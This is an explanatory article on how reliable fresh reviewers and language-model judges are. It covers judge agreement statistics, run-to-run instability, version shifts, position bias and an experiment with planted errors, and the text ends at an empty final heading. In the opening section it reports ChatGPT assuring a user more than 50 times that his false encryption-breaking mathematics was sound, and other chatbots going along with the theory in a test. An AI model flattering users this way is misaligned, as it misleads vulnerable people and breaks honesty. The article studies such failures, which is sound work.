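# How reliable are fresh evaluators and language models as judges of claims and outputs?

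## What is a fresh evaluator, and what would make its judgement reliable?

A fresh evaluator is a person or an AI model that judges a claim or a piece of work without having seen how it was produced. Journals use fresh evaluators when they send a manuscript to referees who took no part in the research, and software teams use them when one programmer reviews another's code. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this judging. They grade answers, compare drafts and review programs, and the work they judge often comes from another copy of the same model.

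People usually bring in a fresh evaluator because whoever produced the work tends to approve of it. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT developing what he believed was a new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments. Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed the episode from the full transcript in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, written for The New York Times. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time, still answering "The work is sound" near the end. He then described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)."

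Gemini was right. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the reporters and found nothing persuasive in them. In a small test of why the two chatbots had differed, Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of the conversation, each fewer than 20 messages long, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply. Both models went along with the theory, whichever part of the conversation the excerpt came from. This suggests that the difference came more from the conversation than from a weakness specific to ChatGPT. The effect varies between models, though. A later study, reported by 404 Media, tested chatbots on delusional claims at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116, and found GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 much safer than the older GPT-4o.

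Still, the case is weaker evidence for fresh evaluation than it first appears. Gemini was a different model from the one that had built the theory, and it judged Brooks's description without working through the formulas. A recruiter who says he has cracked modern encryption in three weeks with a chatbot is almost certainly mistaken, so a judge that rejected every such claim without reading it would also have been right here.

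Many people have been in Brooks's position. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) advises them to take the idea to a leading model they have not yet discussed it with, and to decide beforehand how they will treat the answer. One reader objected that it is better to engage with the model's criticisms. The reply was that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on the details but lack a judgement of the whole idea, and that without a prior commitment they will dismiss an answer they dislike. Both sides have a point. A criticism that someone can check is worth more than a verdict alone, but a person who has spent three weeks absorbed in a theory is badly placed to check it.

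### What a judge sees

A judge is any person or model that gives a verdict, score or preference on a claim or output. The production context is the instructions, conversation and reasoning that led to the claim or output. A fresh evaluator judges without access to that conversation or reasoning. An in-session review is a model's review of work in the same conversation that produced it.

Besides the item itself, a judge may be given any of the following: the producer's task, the evidence behind the claim, the producer's reasoning, the author's identity, and earlier verdicts from others. A judge who doesn't know the task can tell whether an answer is coherent but not whether it answers the question. The producer's reasoning may expose a mistake, but it is also an argument for the conclusion. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, separated some of these kinds of information by setting up four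 reviewers, all running the same model.

| Reviewer in Song's experiment | Finished work | Original instructions | Full conversation | Earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Same session, second review | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New session with the instructions | yes | yes | no | no |
| New session with the work alone | yes | no | no | no |

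The last two rows are both fresh evaluators, though one keeps some of the production context. Software companies already build this separation into their products. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming assistant Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that is given only the changed code and a list of criteria, so that it judges the result without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

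A judge in a new session may still have too much information, or it may have too little. Some chatbots carry memories from one conversation to the next, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who read Brooks's transcript for Hill and Freedman, pointed out that a new chat with such a system is not really fresh. As an example of too little information, Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, describes a developer who asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds and receives a design that specifies five minutes. A reviewer who has only the design can read it carefully, explain exactly when a command expires, and still approve a document that breaks the agreement. In Farrag's experiment, a reviewer that also had the drafting conversation caught 94.8% of the decisions missing from a design, against 62.4% for the same model with the document alone.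 Farrag also examined the documentation of eight design tools and found that seven describe a review step and four of those prescribe a fresh context, but only two name the original requirements as something the reviewer should read.

### How models became judges, and the forms judging takes

Language models came into wide use as evaluators after 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post. These requests have no answer key, and having people grade the responses takes time and money. They wrote 80 two-part questions, the MT-Bench set, and collected answers from six models. Then they had OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the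 time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This paper is the source of the finding that a model matches people "over 80%" of the time, which did much to make model judging respectable.

The 85% figure excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, so those pairs are excluded too. This cut the number of votes behind the GPT-4 figure from 1,343 to 859, leaving the easier two thirds of the material. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

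The same paper set out the three forms that most model judging still takes. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for small differences, but comparing n models takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. It also invites position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the order. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, say from 1 to 10. This needs fewer judgements, but it can miss a slight difference between two good answers, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

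Reference-guided grading gives the judge a solution to compare answers with, which makes the task closer to matching than to answering an open question. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem separately first and then use its own solution as the reference, the failures dropped to 3. Its solutions were good enough on these problems, but on harder ones they may be wrong, and the judge may then repeat its mistake with more confidence.

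### Random error, bias and validity

A judge can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Suppose the score it gives to an item on one occasion is

score = quality + bias + random error,

where the bias comes back every time the judge meets that item and the random error averages out to zero. If the random error has variance σ², the average of n independent repeats has error variance σ²/n. Asking ten times therefore makes the verdict a good deal steadier and leaves the bias exactly where it was.

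Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgements of the same item agree, and validity is how closely a judgement tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Repeating the question can improve reliability without changing validity. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, so its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but carry no information about the answers.

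A biased judge can still rank systems correctly if its bias affects them all similarly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares such a judge to a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order. The paper tested 13 judge models on nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions, giving the judges the correct answers. Mistral 7B, a small model, behaved somewhat like the strict teacher. Its individual marks agreed only moderately with people's, but its ranking of the nine models correlated 0.98 with the human ranking. Gemma 2B, another small model, scored some of the nine higher than people did and others much lower. Bias that varies like this can distort the ranking as well as the scores. A judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but unfit to certify that either is correct.

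### Which verdict to believe

Two rates measure the validity of yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. (Some fields define a "positive" as a detected fault, which swaps the two names.) A judge that rejects everything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Brooks asked Gemini only one question, about an incorrect claim, so the test could not distinguish such a judge from one that can tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

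Even when both rates are known, how much to trust a verdict depends on how common sound work is among the items. Suppose a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% evaluates 1,000 claimed breakthroughs, of which 50 are real. It accepts 45 of the real ones and rejects 760 of the 950 false ones. More than 99% of its 765 rejections are correct, but only 19% of its 235 acceptances are.

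If the same judge reviews 1,000 pieces of routine work, of which 950 are sound, it rejects 40 of the 50 faulty pieces and 95 of the sound ones, so fewer than a third of its rejections are justified. Anthropic similarly warns its users that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is fine, and that programmers who act on every finding end up with needlessly complicated code.

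This partly settles the disagreement between ChatGPT and Gemini. Brooks had good reason to believe Gemini's rejection, mainly because claims like his are nearly always false and because ChatGPT had given him the same reassurance more than 50 times, whatever he asked. If he had brought Gemini a routine calculation that a competent colleague had already checked, the same objection would have justified rechecking the calculation, but not much more.

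### Measuring agreement

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires reference labels, which are verdicts from people or a mechanical check to compare with the judge's own. These labels are often unavailable, so researchers measure agreement instead. They can compare a judge with itself on the same items at different times, which is called test-retest reliability, or compare two judges with each other. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which the verdicts match, but it overstates the reliability of judges who give nearly every item the same verdict.

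Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the two judges kept their own rates of yes and no but gave their verdicts independently. With two possible verdicts, pₑ is the product of the judges' yes rates plus the product of their no rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

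Suppose two judges judge the same 200 items and agree on 170, or 85%. If both say yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If both say yes 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17.

| Each judge's yes rate | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
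| 50% | 85 | 85 | 30 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 165 | 5 | 30 | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

The counts of "no" verdicts explain the drop. In the lower row, each judge rejects 20 items, but they reject only five items in common. If used to catch faulty work, these judges would mostly disagree about which work is faulty.

Published results show the same contrast. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, people and a model judge agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt to context, two model judges agreed more often, on 90.7% of items, but their kappa was 0.40. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives roughly 54% in the first case and 84% in the second.

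Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an early version of their paper but then dropped it. Kappa computes chance agreement from each judge's own yes rate, so it does not fully penalize a difference in strictness between the judges, which the researcher wanted to measure. They switched to Scott's pi, which uses the same formula but computes chance agreement from the average of the two judges' yes rates. If one judge says yes to 90% of items and the other to 60%, and they agree on 70%, Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Scott's pi is 0.20. The two measures are equal when the judges' yes rates are equal.

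Neither statistic shows why two judges agree. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six model judges assessed how well AI agents had used software tools. Their average agreement was 79.1% when the prompt included the reference answer and 92.6% when it did not. Kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56. The paper attributes the higher agreement to the prompt without the answer, which pushed the judges' verdicts into a narrower range, rather than to genuine consensus.

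## Does a judge give the same verdict twice, and does a steady verdict mean a correct one?

The simplest test of a judge is to give it the same item again. A language model may give a different verdict because it draws its words at random, because the computers running it processed the request differently, or because the company replaced it with a newer version. The person asking may also have changed the wording of the request or the rating scale. The different verdict alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

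### Random draws

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable option, and at temperature 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair, though most pairs had less disagreement than this. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on around 30% of the pairs, but on another 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. For one reasoning question, the most common verdict came up in only 44% of the runs, which was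 possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

The study's design raised these rates. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so the two answers often differed little in quality. The order of the answers also varied at random from run to run, which may have caused some of the changed verdicts.

A majority vote over several runs is steadier than a single run. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. But the 50-run verdict is only the judge's own most common answer, and it may be wrong.

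Lowering the temperature removes part of the variation between repeated scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored student essays repeatedly at temperature 0.7, and eleven of them then rescored a subset of the essays at temperature 0. Random sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. The judges' average strictness hardly changed, moving by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

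### The same request with fixed settings

At temperature 0 the same input should always give the same output, but commercial services don't guarantee this. They process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too.

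*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often this kind of variation changes a verdict. In a pilot with 50 user requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same two answers to each request ten times, with identical inputs. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 requests. On the other ten, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time on average, which brings the average across all 50 to 6.4%.

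The full study used four judges, all running on Google's cloud platform. They compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, again with ten runs each. One of the four did not finish AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate rose to 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed between runs. On those comparisons, runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time for every judge.

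Ayyagari did not establish what caused the variation. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored response instead of running the model again.

Changes like these can cancel out when a ranking rests on hundreds of questions, but not when someone asks for one verdict on one piece of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same model first, and the same models in its top three and top five, in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and on Arena-Hard its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Even with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other on Arena-Hard were too small to be statistically reliable. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved, because 500 questions are too few to separate models with such similar scores.

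### Replaying a request the next day

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to study whether a model can tell from partial working if a solution will turn out to be correct. They first had to show that their judge was stable. In each request, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. Zhu and Zhang decided in advance that at least 99 of 100 rankings had to stay the same when they sent byte-identical requests the next day. Only 78 did, although the model's name and every other technical detail they recorded were unchanged.

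At first this looked like an overnight change. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Waiting a day made no measurable difference, so the original test would probably have failed even if it had been run within a single day. Services from four providers showed similar instability, with same-day agreement between 74% and 88%.

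Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on a separate server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the size of the group. Agreement was 98.7% when the server had no other work and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy use can therefore produce as much instability as is seen on commercial services, though this does not prove it is the cause there.

The 78% figure also depends on a strict measure, which counts a ranking of ten solutions as changed if any of its 45 pairs switches order. In half of the 22 changed rankings, the only difference was a swap between two neighbouring solutions. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. This judge is therefore more reliable for picking a winner than for producing a full ranking.

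In an earlier test, Zhu and Zhang had the judge estimate the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and ranked the solutions by those estimates. When they repeated the test, the estimates typically moved by less than one percentage point, yet the rankings correlated only 0.40 with the originals. The four solutions were usually all correct or all incorrect, so there was almost nothing to rank, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth. In a simulation, even averaging 500 yes-or-no verdicts for each estimate never reached the stability they had required. Unstable verdicts can therefore come from the items as well as from the judge, and repeating the question does not help when the items are equal.

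### A new version of the judge

Companies regularly replace their models with newer versions, and people often assume that the newer version will be a stricter judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this by having three pairs of old and new versions of freely downloadable models score the same pool of machine-learning research proposals. They then looked at which proposals scored in the top 30%, as a funder or an automated research system might.

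| Change of version | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over repeating the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because the judges ran at temperature 0.6, so part of the list would have changed anyway. For Qwen and Mistral, this sampling randomness explained most of the turnover. The newer models also shifted in different directions. The newer Qwen was more lenient, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Zhang and Yang tested separately, was stricter than GPT-5.4.

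The newer Mistral instead gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores nearly useless. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of faults it listed still helped to separate sound proposals from flawed ones. A repeat test could easily miss this problem with the scores. If a judge gives the same score 93% of the time, whatever it reads, two runs will match at least 86% of the time (0.93 × 0.93). The failure was specific to the task, since the same version's scores still separated good computer code from bad.

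Changes in strictness between model versions can be large enough to affect people's results. Sunkavalli's main dataset was 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, marked from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average mark. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that changed versions between two terms could see its pupils' marks fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. Staying with the old version is not always possible, because models can be withdrawn, as one of the twelve was partway through the study.

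### Wording and rating scale

Rewording a request can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the judging instructions and tried both on ten questions, with 20 runs of each. The majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases. Some of those questions were probably close to evenly split, so the majority could also have changed if the original wording had been run again.

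Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide and checked whether the judges stayed in the same order from most lenient to strictest. About 6% of the pairs of judges swapped places in Portuguese, and about 22% did in English. A finding that one judge is stricter than another may therefore hold only for the wording of the guide they were given.

Even the letters used for the answers can affect a judge's verdicts. In one test, Zhu and Zhang had a judge answer A or B to show whether a solution was correct, then swapped what the letters meant. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.63, so swapping the letters tended to reverse the ranking. The judge was biased towards one letter, and the solutions were so similar that this bias was enough to decide their order. In later tests, they asked each question both ways and averaged the results.

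Scoring answers separately or comparing them directly affects how strong a judge's preference appears. When Yagubyan's judges scored the answers one at a time, the two answers in a pair differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the same judges had to compare the answers directly, they usually picked a winner. A direct comparison can turn a very slight preference into a definite verdict without showing how slight the preference was.

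Ayyagari also had the judges score answers from 1 to 10, using MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions from Zheng and colleagues' study. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 9.58, which leaves little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, so an average of 8 would be a good result from Claude but a poor one from Gemini.

Asking for several scores at once also makes the scores less independent. When Sunkavalli's judges marked five aspects of an essay in one response, the five marks rose and fell together more than the differences between essays could explain. Requesting each mark separately roughly halved this effect.

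### Why the studies report different rates

Published rates of disagreement range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20%, partly because the studies count different things. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers ten times and prefers the first answer nine times. Yagubyan counts the share of runs that differ from the majority, which is 10%. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that differ from each other. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the odd run differs from each of the other nine, so the rate is 9/45, or 20%. With a split of seven to three, the two measures give 30% and 47%.

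On Ayyagari's measure, Yagubyan's 13.6% would therefore be higher, probably between 14% and 24%. The two studies' results differ by more than their headline figures do, which is unsurprising given Yagubyan's higher temperature, closely matched answers and shuffled order.

The judges and the tasks differ as well:

| Study | Task | What counts as a disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | choose between two strong answers | a run that differs from the majority of 50 | 13.6% |
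| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard | compare an answer with a fixed reference answer | two runs that differ from each other | 4.9% |
| Zhu and Zhang, next-day replay | rank ten solutions | any change in the ranking | 22% |
| Ayyagari, Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard | compare an answer with a fixed reference answer | two runs that differ from each other | 0.13% |

A statement that a judge is "95% consistent" therefore means little unless it comes with the task and the measure.

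### Consistent judges that favour a position

None of these repeat tests can show that a judge is right. Norman and colleagues studied consistency and bias together, in the largest test of model judges so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers. The models judged paired answers from three collections. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. All the judges ran at temperature 0, and those that normally reason at length before answering ran with that reasoning switched off or restricted. The results may therefore not carry over to their usual settings.

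For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison three to five times and also showed the two answers in both orders. They measured how consistently each judge agreed with itself, using a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two runs.

| Judge | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
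| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of all the judges, yet almost a fifth of its MT-Bench verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Its repeated runs hardly ever differed, so random variation cannot explain those changes. MiniMax M2.7's verdicts changed nearly as often when the answers were swapped, but its repeated runs differed more often, so some of its changes were probably random.

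A judge can be this consistent and this biased because a repeat test normally keeps everything the same, including the order of the answers. Ayyagari's main study, for example, always showed the reference answer first, so a constant preference for the first answer would not have caused disagreement between runs.

A simple model shows what swapping the order can repair. Let q be how much better the judge finds answer X than answer Y, and let b be the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. Its overall preference for X is then

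q + b when X comes first, and q − b when X comes second.

If the size of q is greater than b, the same answer wins in both orders. If it is smaller, the answer shown first wins, so the verdict flips when the order changes. Judging the pair in both orders therefore reveals which verdicts depended on position. Averaging the preference over the two orders gives q, which removes the effect of position.

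Swapping the order of the answers doesn't always show which one is better, though. If the judge names only a winner and picks a different answer after the swap, the pair counts as a tie. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce a tie on every pair. Swapping also doesn't remove a bias toward some feature of the answers themselves, such as length, because that feature moves with the answer.

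Norman and colleagues also report a score for position bias, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They define it as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. These scores don't fit well with the table above. If there are no ties, a judge that changes 18.9% of its verdicts when the order changes can favour the first position by at most half of that, or about 0.095. Qwen's published score is about twice as large. Ties may have distorted it, or they may have calculated the difference between the two positions' shares of wins instead. The share of verdicts that changed with the order is easier to interpret.

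### Does raw agreement overstate kappa by 33 to 41 points?

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with people's. For each of the 21 judges, the percentage of matching verdicts on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They conclude that the agreement percentages usually reported greatly overstate how well judges can tell good answers from bad.

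Chance correction cannot account for a gap this large. The best judge on this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). With those figures, kappa should be

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77,

which is less than 8 points below the raw agreement.

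The two figures more likely differ because they cover different items. The raw percentage leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67.4% agreement on the full set. That is close to the 66% agreement with people that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they included ties, compared with 85% without them. If so, leaving out ties accounts for about 17.5 points of the 33.8-point gap, and chance correction for about 16.3.

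RewardBench's pairs have no ties, so chance agreement is about one half, and kappa can be estimated from raw agreement and compared with the published figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of 0.91. The published kappa is 0.898.

The judges' main weakness on MT-Bench is therefore that they often disagree with people about whether two answers are tied. This matters when a judge has to decide whether a revision made any difference, but much less when one answer is clearly better. Norman and colleagues are right that a raw agreement percentage can mislead, but here leaving out the ties misleads at least as much as chance agreement does.

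### Steady marks can still be wrong

The essay study shows that repeated marking can do little for accuracy. For nine of the twelve judges, a single mark was repeatable enough to meet the standard Sunkavalli had set in advance, and the other three needed two marks. But the judges still differed widely in the marks they gave. Llama 3.3, the most lenient, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, averaged 189 points below them.

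Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation lets us estimate how much repeated marking would help. Excluding differences between the essays and between the topics, the variance in the marks was about 9,640, a standard deviation of 98 points. Differences between repeats by the same judge accounted for only 1,877 of that variance. Averaging an unlimited number of repeats would remove this part but leave a standard deviation of 88 points, because judges also differ in strictness and disagree about particular essays.

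Judges are usually chosen by how well their marks correlate with human marks, which would not have revealed the differences in strictness. Correlation ignores whether a judge marks everyone up or down, and all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human markers but failed with Nova Lite.

### How consistent are people?

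Trained people who share a marking guide can be much closer in strictness than language models are. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had marked independently. The two raters' average marks differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and the strictest model was 15% to 33%. Comparing two people with the extremes of eleven models exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied at least seven times as much on a fairer measure of spread. The best model came closer to one rater's marks than the other rater did on only one of the four sets of essays.

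People agree less when the task is harder to define. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, as Cortes and Lawrence describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

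The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because both committees rejected most papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5%. Corrected for chance agreement, the 2014 result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3. In both years, another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

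These experiments compared different groups of people, so they are closer to comparing two judge models than to running one model twice. Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of the questions (kappa 0.51), but they came from the same company and were choosing between two answers, which is much simpler than reviewing a research paper.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years to see whether the reviewers' scores predicted citations. Among the accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with later citations. There was some correlation among the rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones.

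## Does a fresh evaluator catch errors that the producing session misses?

Testing whether a fresh evaluator catches more errors requires work with known faults and reviewers who differ only in what they have seen. Song attempted this directly in the Cross-Context Review experiment, in which four reviewers ran the same model.

### Planting errors and counting what reviewers find

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors (150 in total), one of each type: a false fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, a passage the audience could misread, and an important omission. In a program for counting business days, for example, the false fact was that Saturday is a working day.

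Each of the four reviewers went through all 30 pieces three times, which gave 360 reviews. A program then compared every reported problem with the planted errors. It scored each pair on line number, shared words and error type, and counted a match if the combined score was high enough.

Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines two rates:

precision = planted errors found / problems reported

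recall = planted errors found / planted errors present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a text contains five planted errors and a reviewer reports four problems, one of which is a planted error, the reviewer has a precision of 25%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 22%.

| Reviewer | Problems reported per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
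|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session with the work alone | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the instructions | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

All four scores are low. Even the best reviewers found fewer than 1.5 of the five planted errors in a typical piece, and most of the problems they reported matched none of them. Some of those reports may have identified real, unplanted faults. The scores are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many errors a reviewer would catch in ordinary use.

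The fresh evaluator that saw only the work scored highest, but only 1.5 points above a single in-session review. It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer of the planted errors. It found more of the critical errors, 40% against 32%, but fewer of the major and minor ones. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

### What the revised version withdrew

The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the fresh review beat all three alternatives and that the reviewers ranked in the same order in every run. But its significance tests used only the first run, and Song later went back to the records and found that the claim about the order was false.

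| F1 in each run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session with the work alone | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
| New session with the instructions | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh review led only in the first run. Its score fell by 12 points in the second, more than the gap between the best and worst reviewers in the overall results.

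Song excluded one run of the single in-session review because of doubts about its records. For every run, the records contain the findings as the controlling session copied them, not the reviewers' raw output. In the excluded run, 92% of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the records, so Song could not confirm that they were what the reviewer wrote. The other runs are also unverified, but Song found no similar sign of a problem in them.

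Leaving out that run changes the conclusion, because the p-value for the fresh review's advantage over a single in-session review rises from 0.043 to 0.26. A p-value of 0.043 means that a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. The p-value for the comparison with the reviewer who had the instructions rises from 0.043 to 0.057, a shift too small to mean much even though it crosses the conventional 0.05 threshold. None of the scores in that comparison changed, but Song adjusts for making three comparisons at once, and the adjustment for one depends on the results of the others.

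A fresh review beat a second in-session review (p = 0.004), the only result that held up. The experiment does not show that a fresh review beats a single in-session review, but scores varied so much from run to run that they could have hidden a modest advantage.

The reviewers also differed in language, with in-session reviewers continuing in Korean and those in new sessions using English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh reviews. But the matching program compared the reviewers' words with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors found by the English reviews. Nobody knows which effect was larger, and both could affect the surviving result. Song also used only one model and only planted errors.

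The paper's own history is a small additional test. Song had two new sessions review the draft, one after the other. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. The second found ten problems with the references, including invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 entries. The version Song then released still credited figures to a paper that does not contain them, and it still made the false claim about the order of the reviewers, which affected the main conclusion.

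### Is a second look enough?

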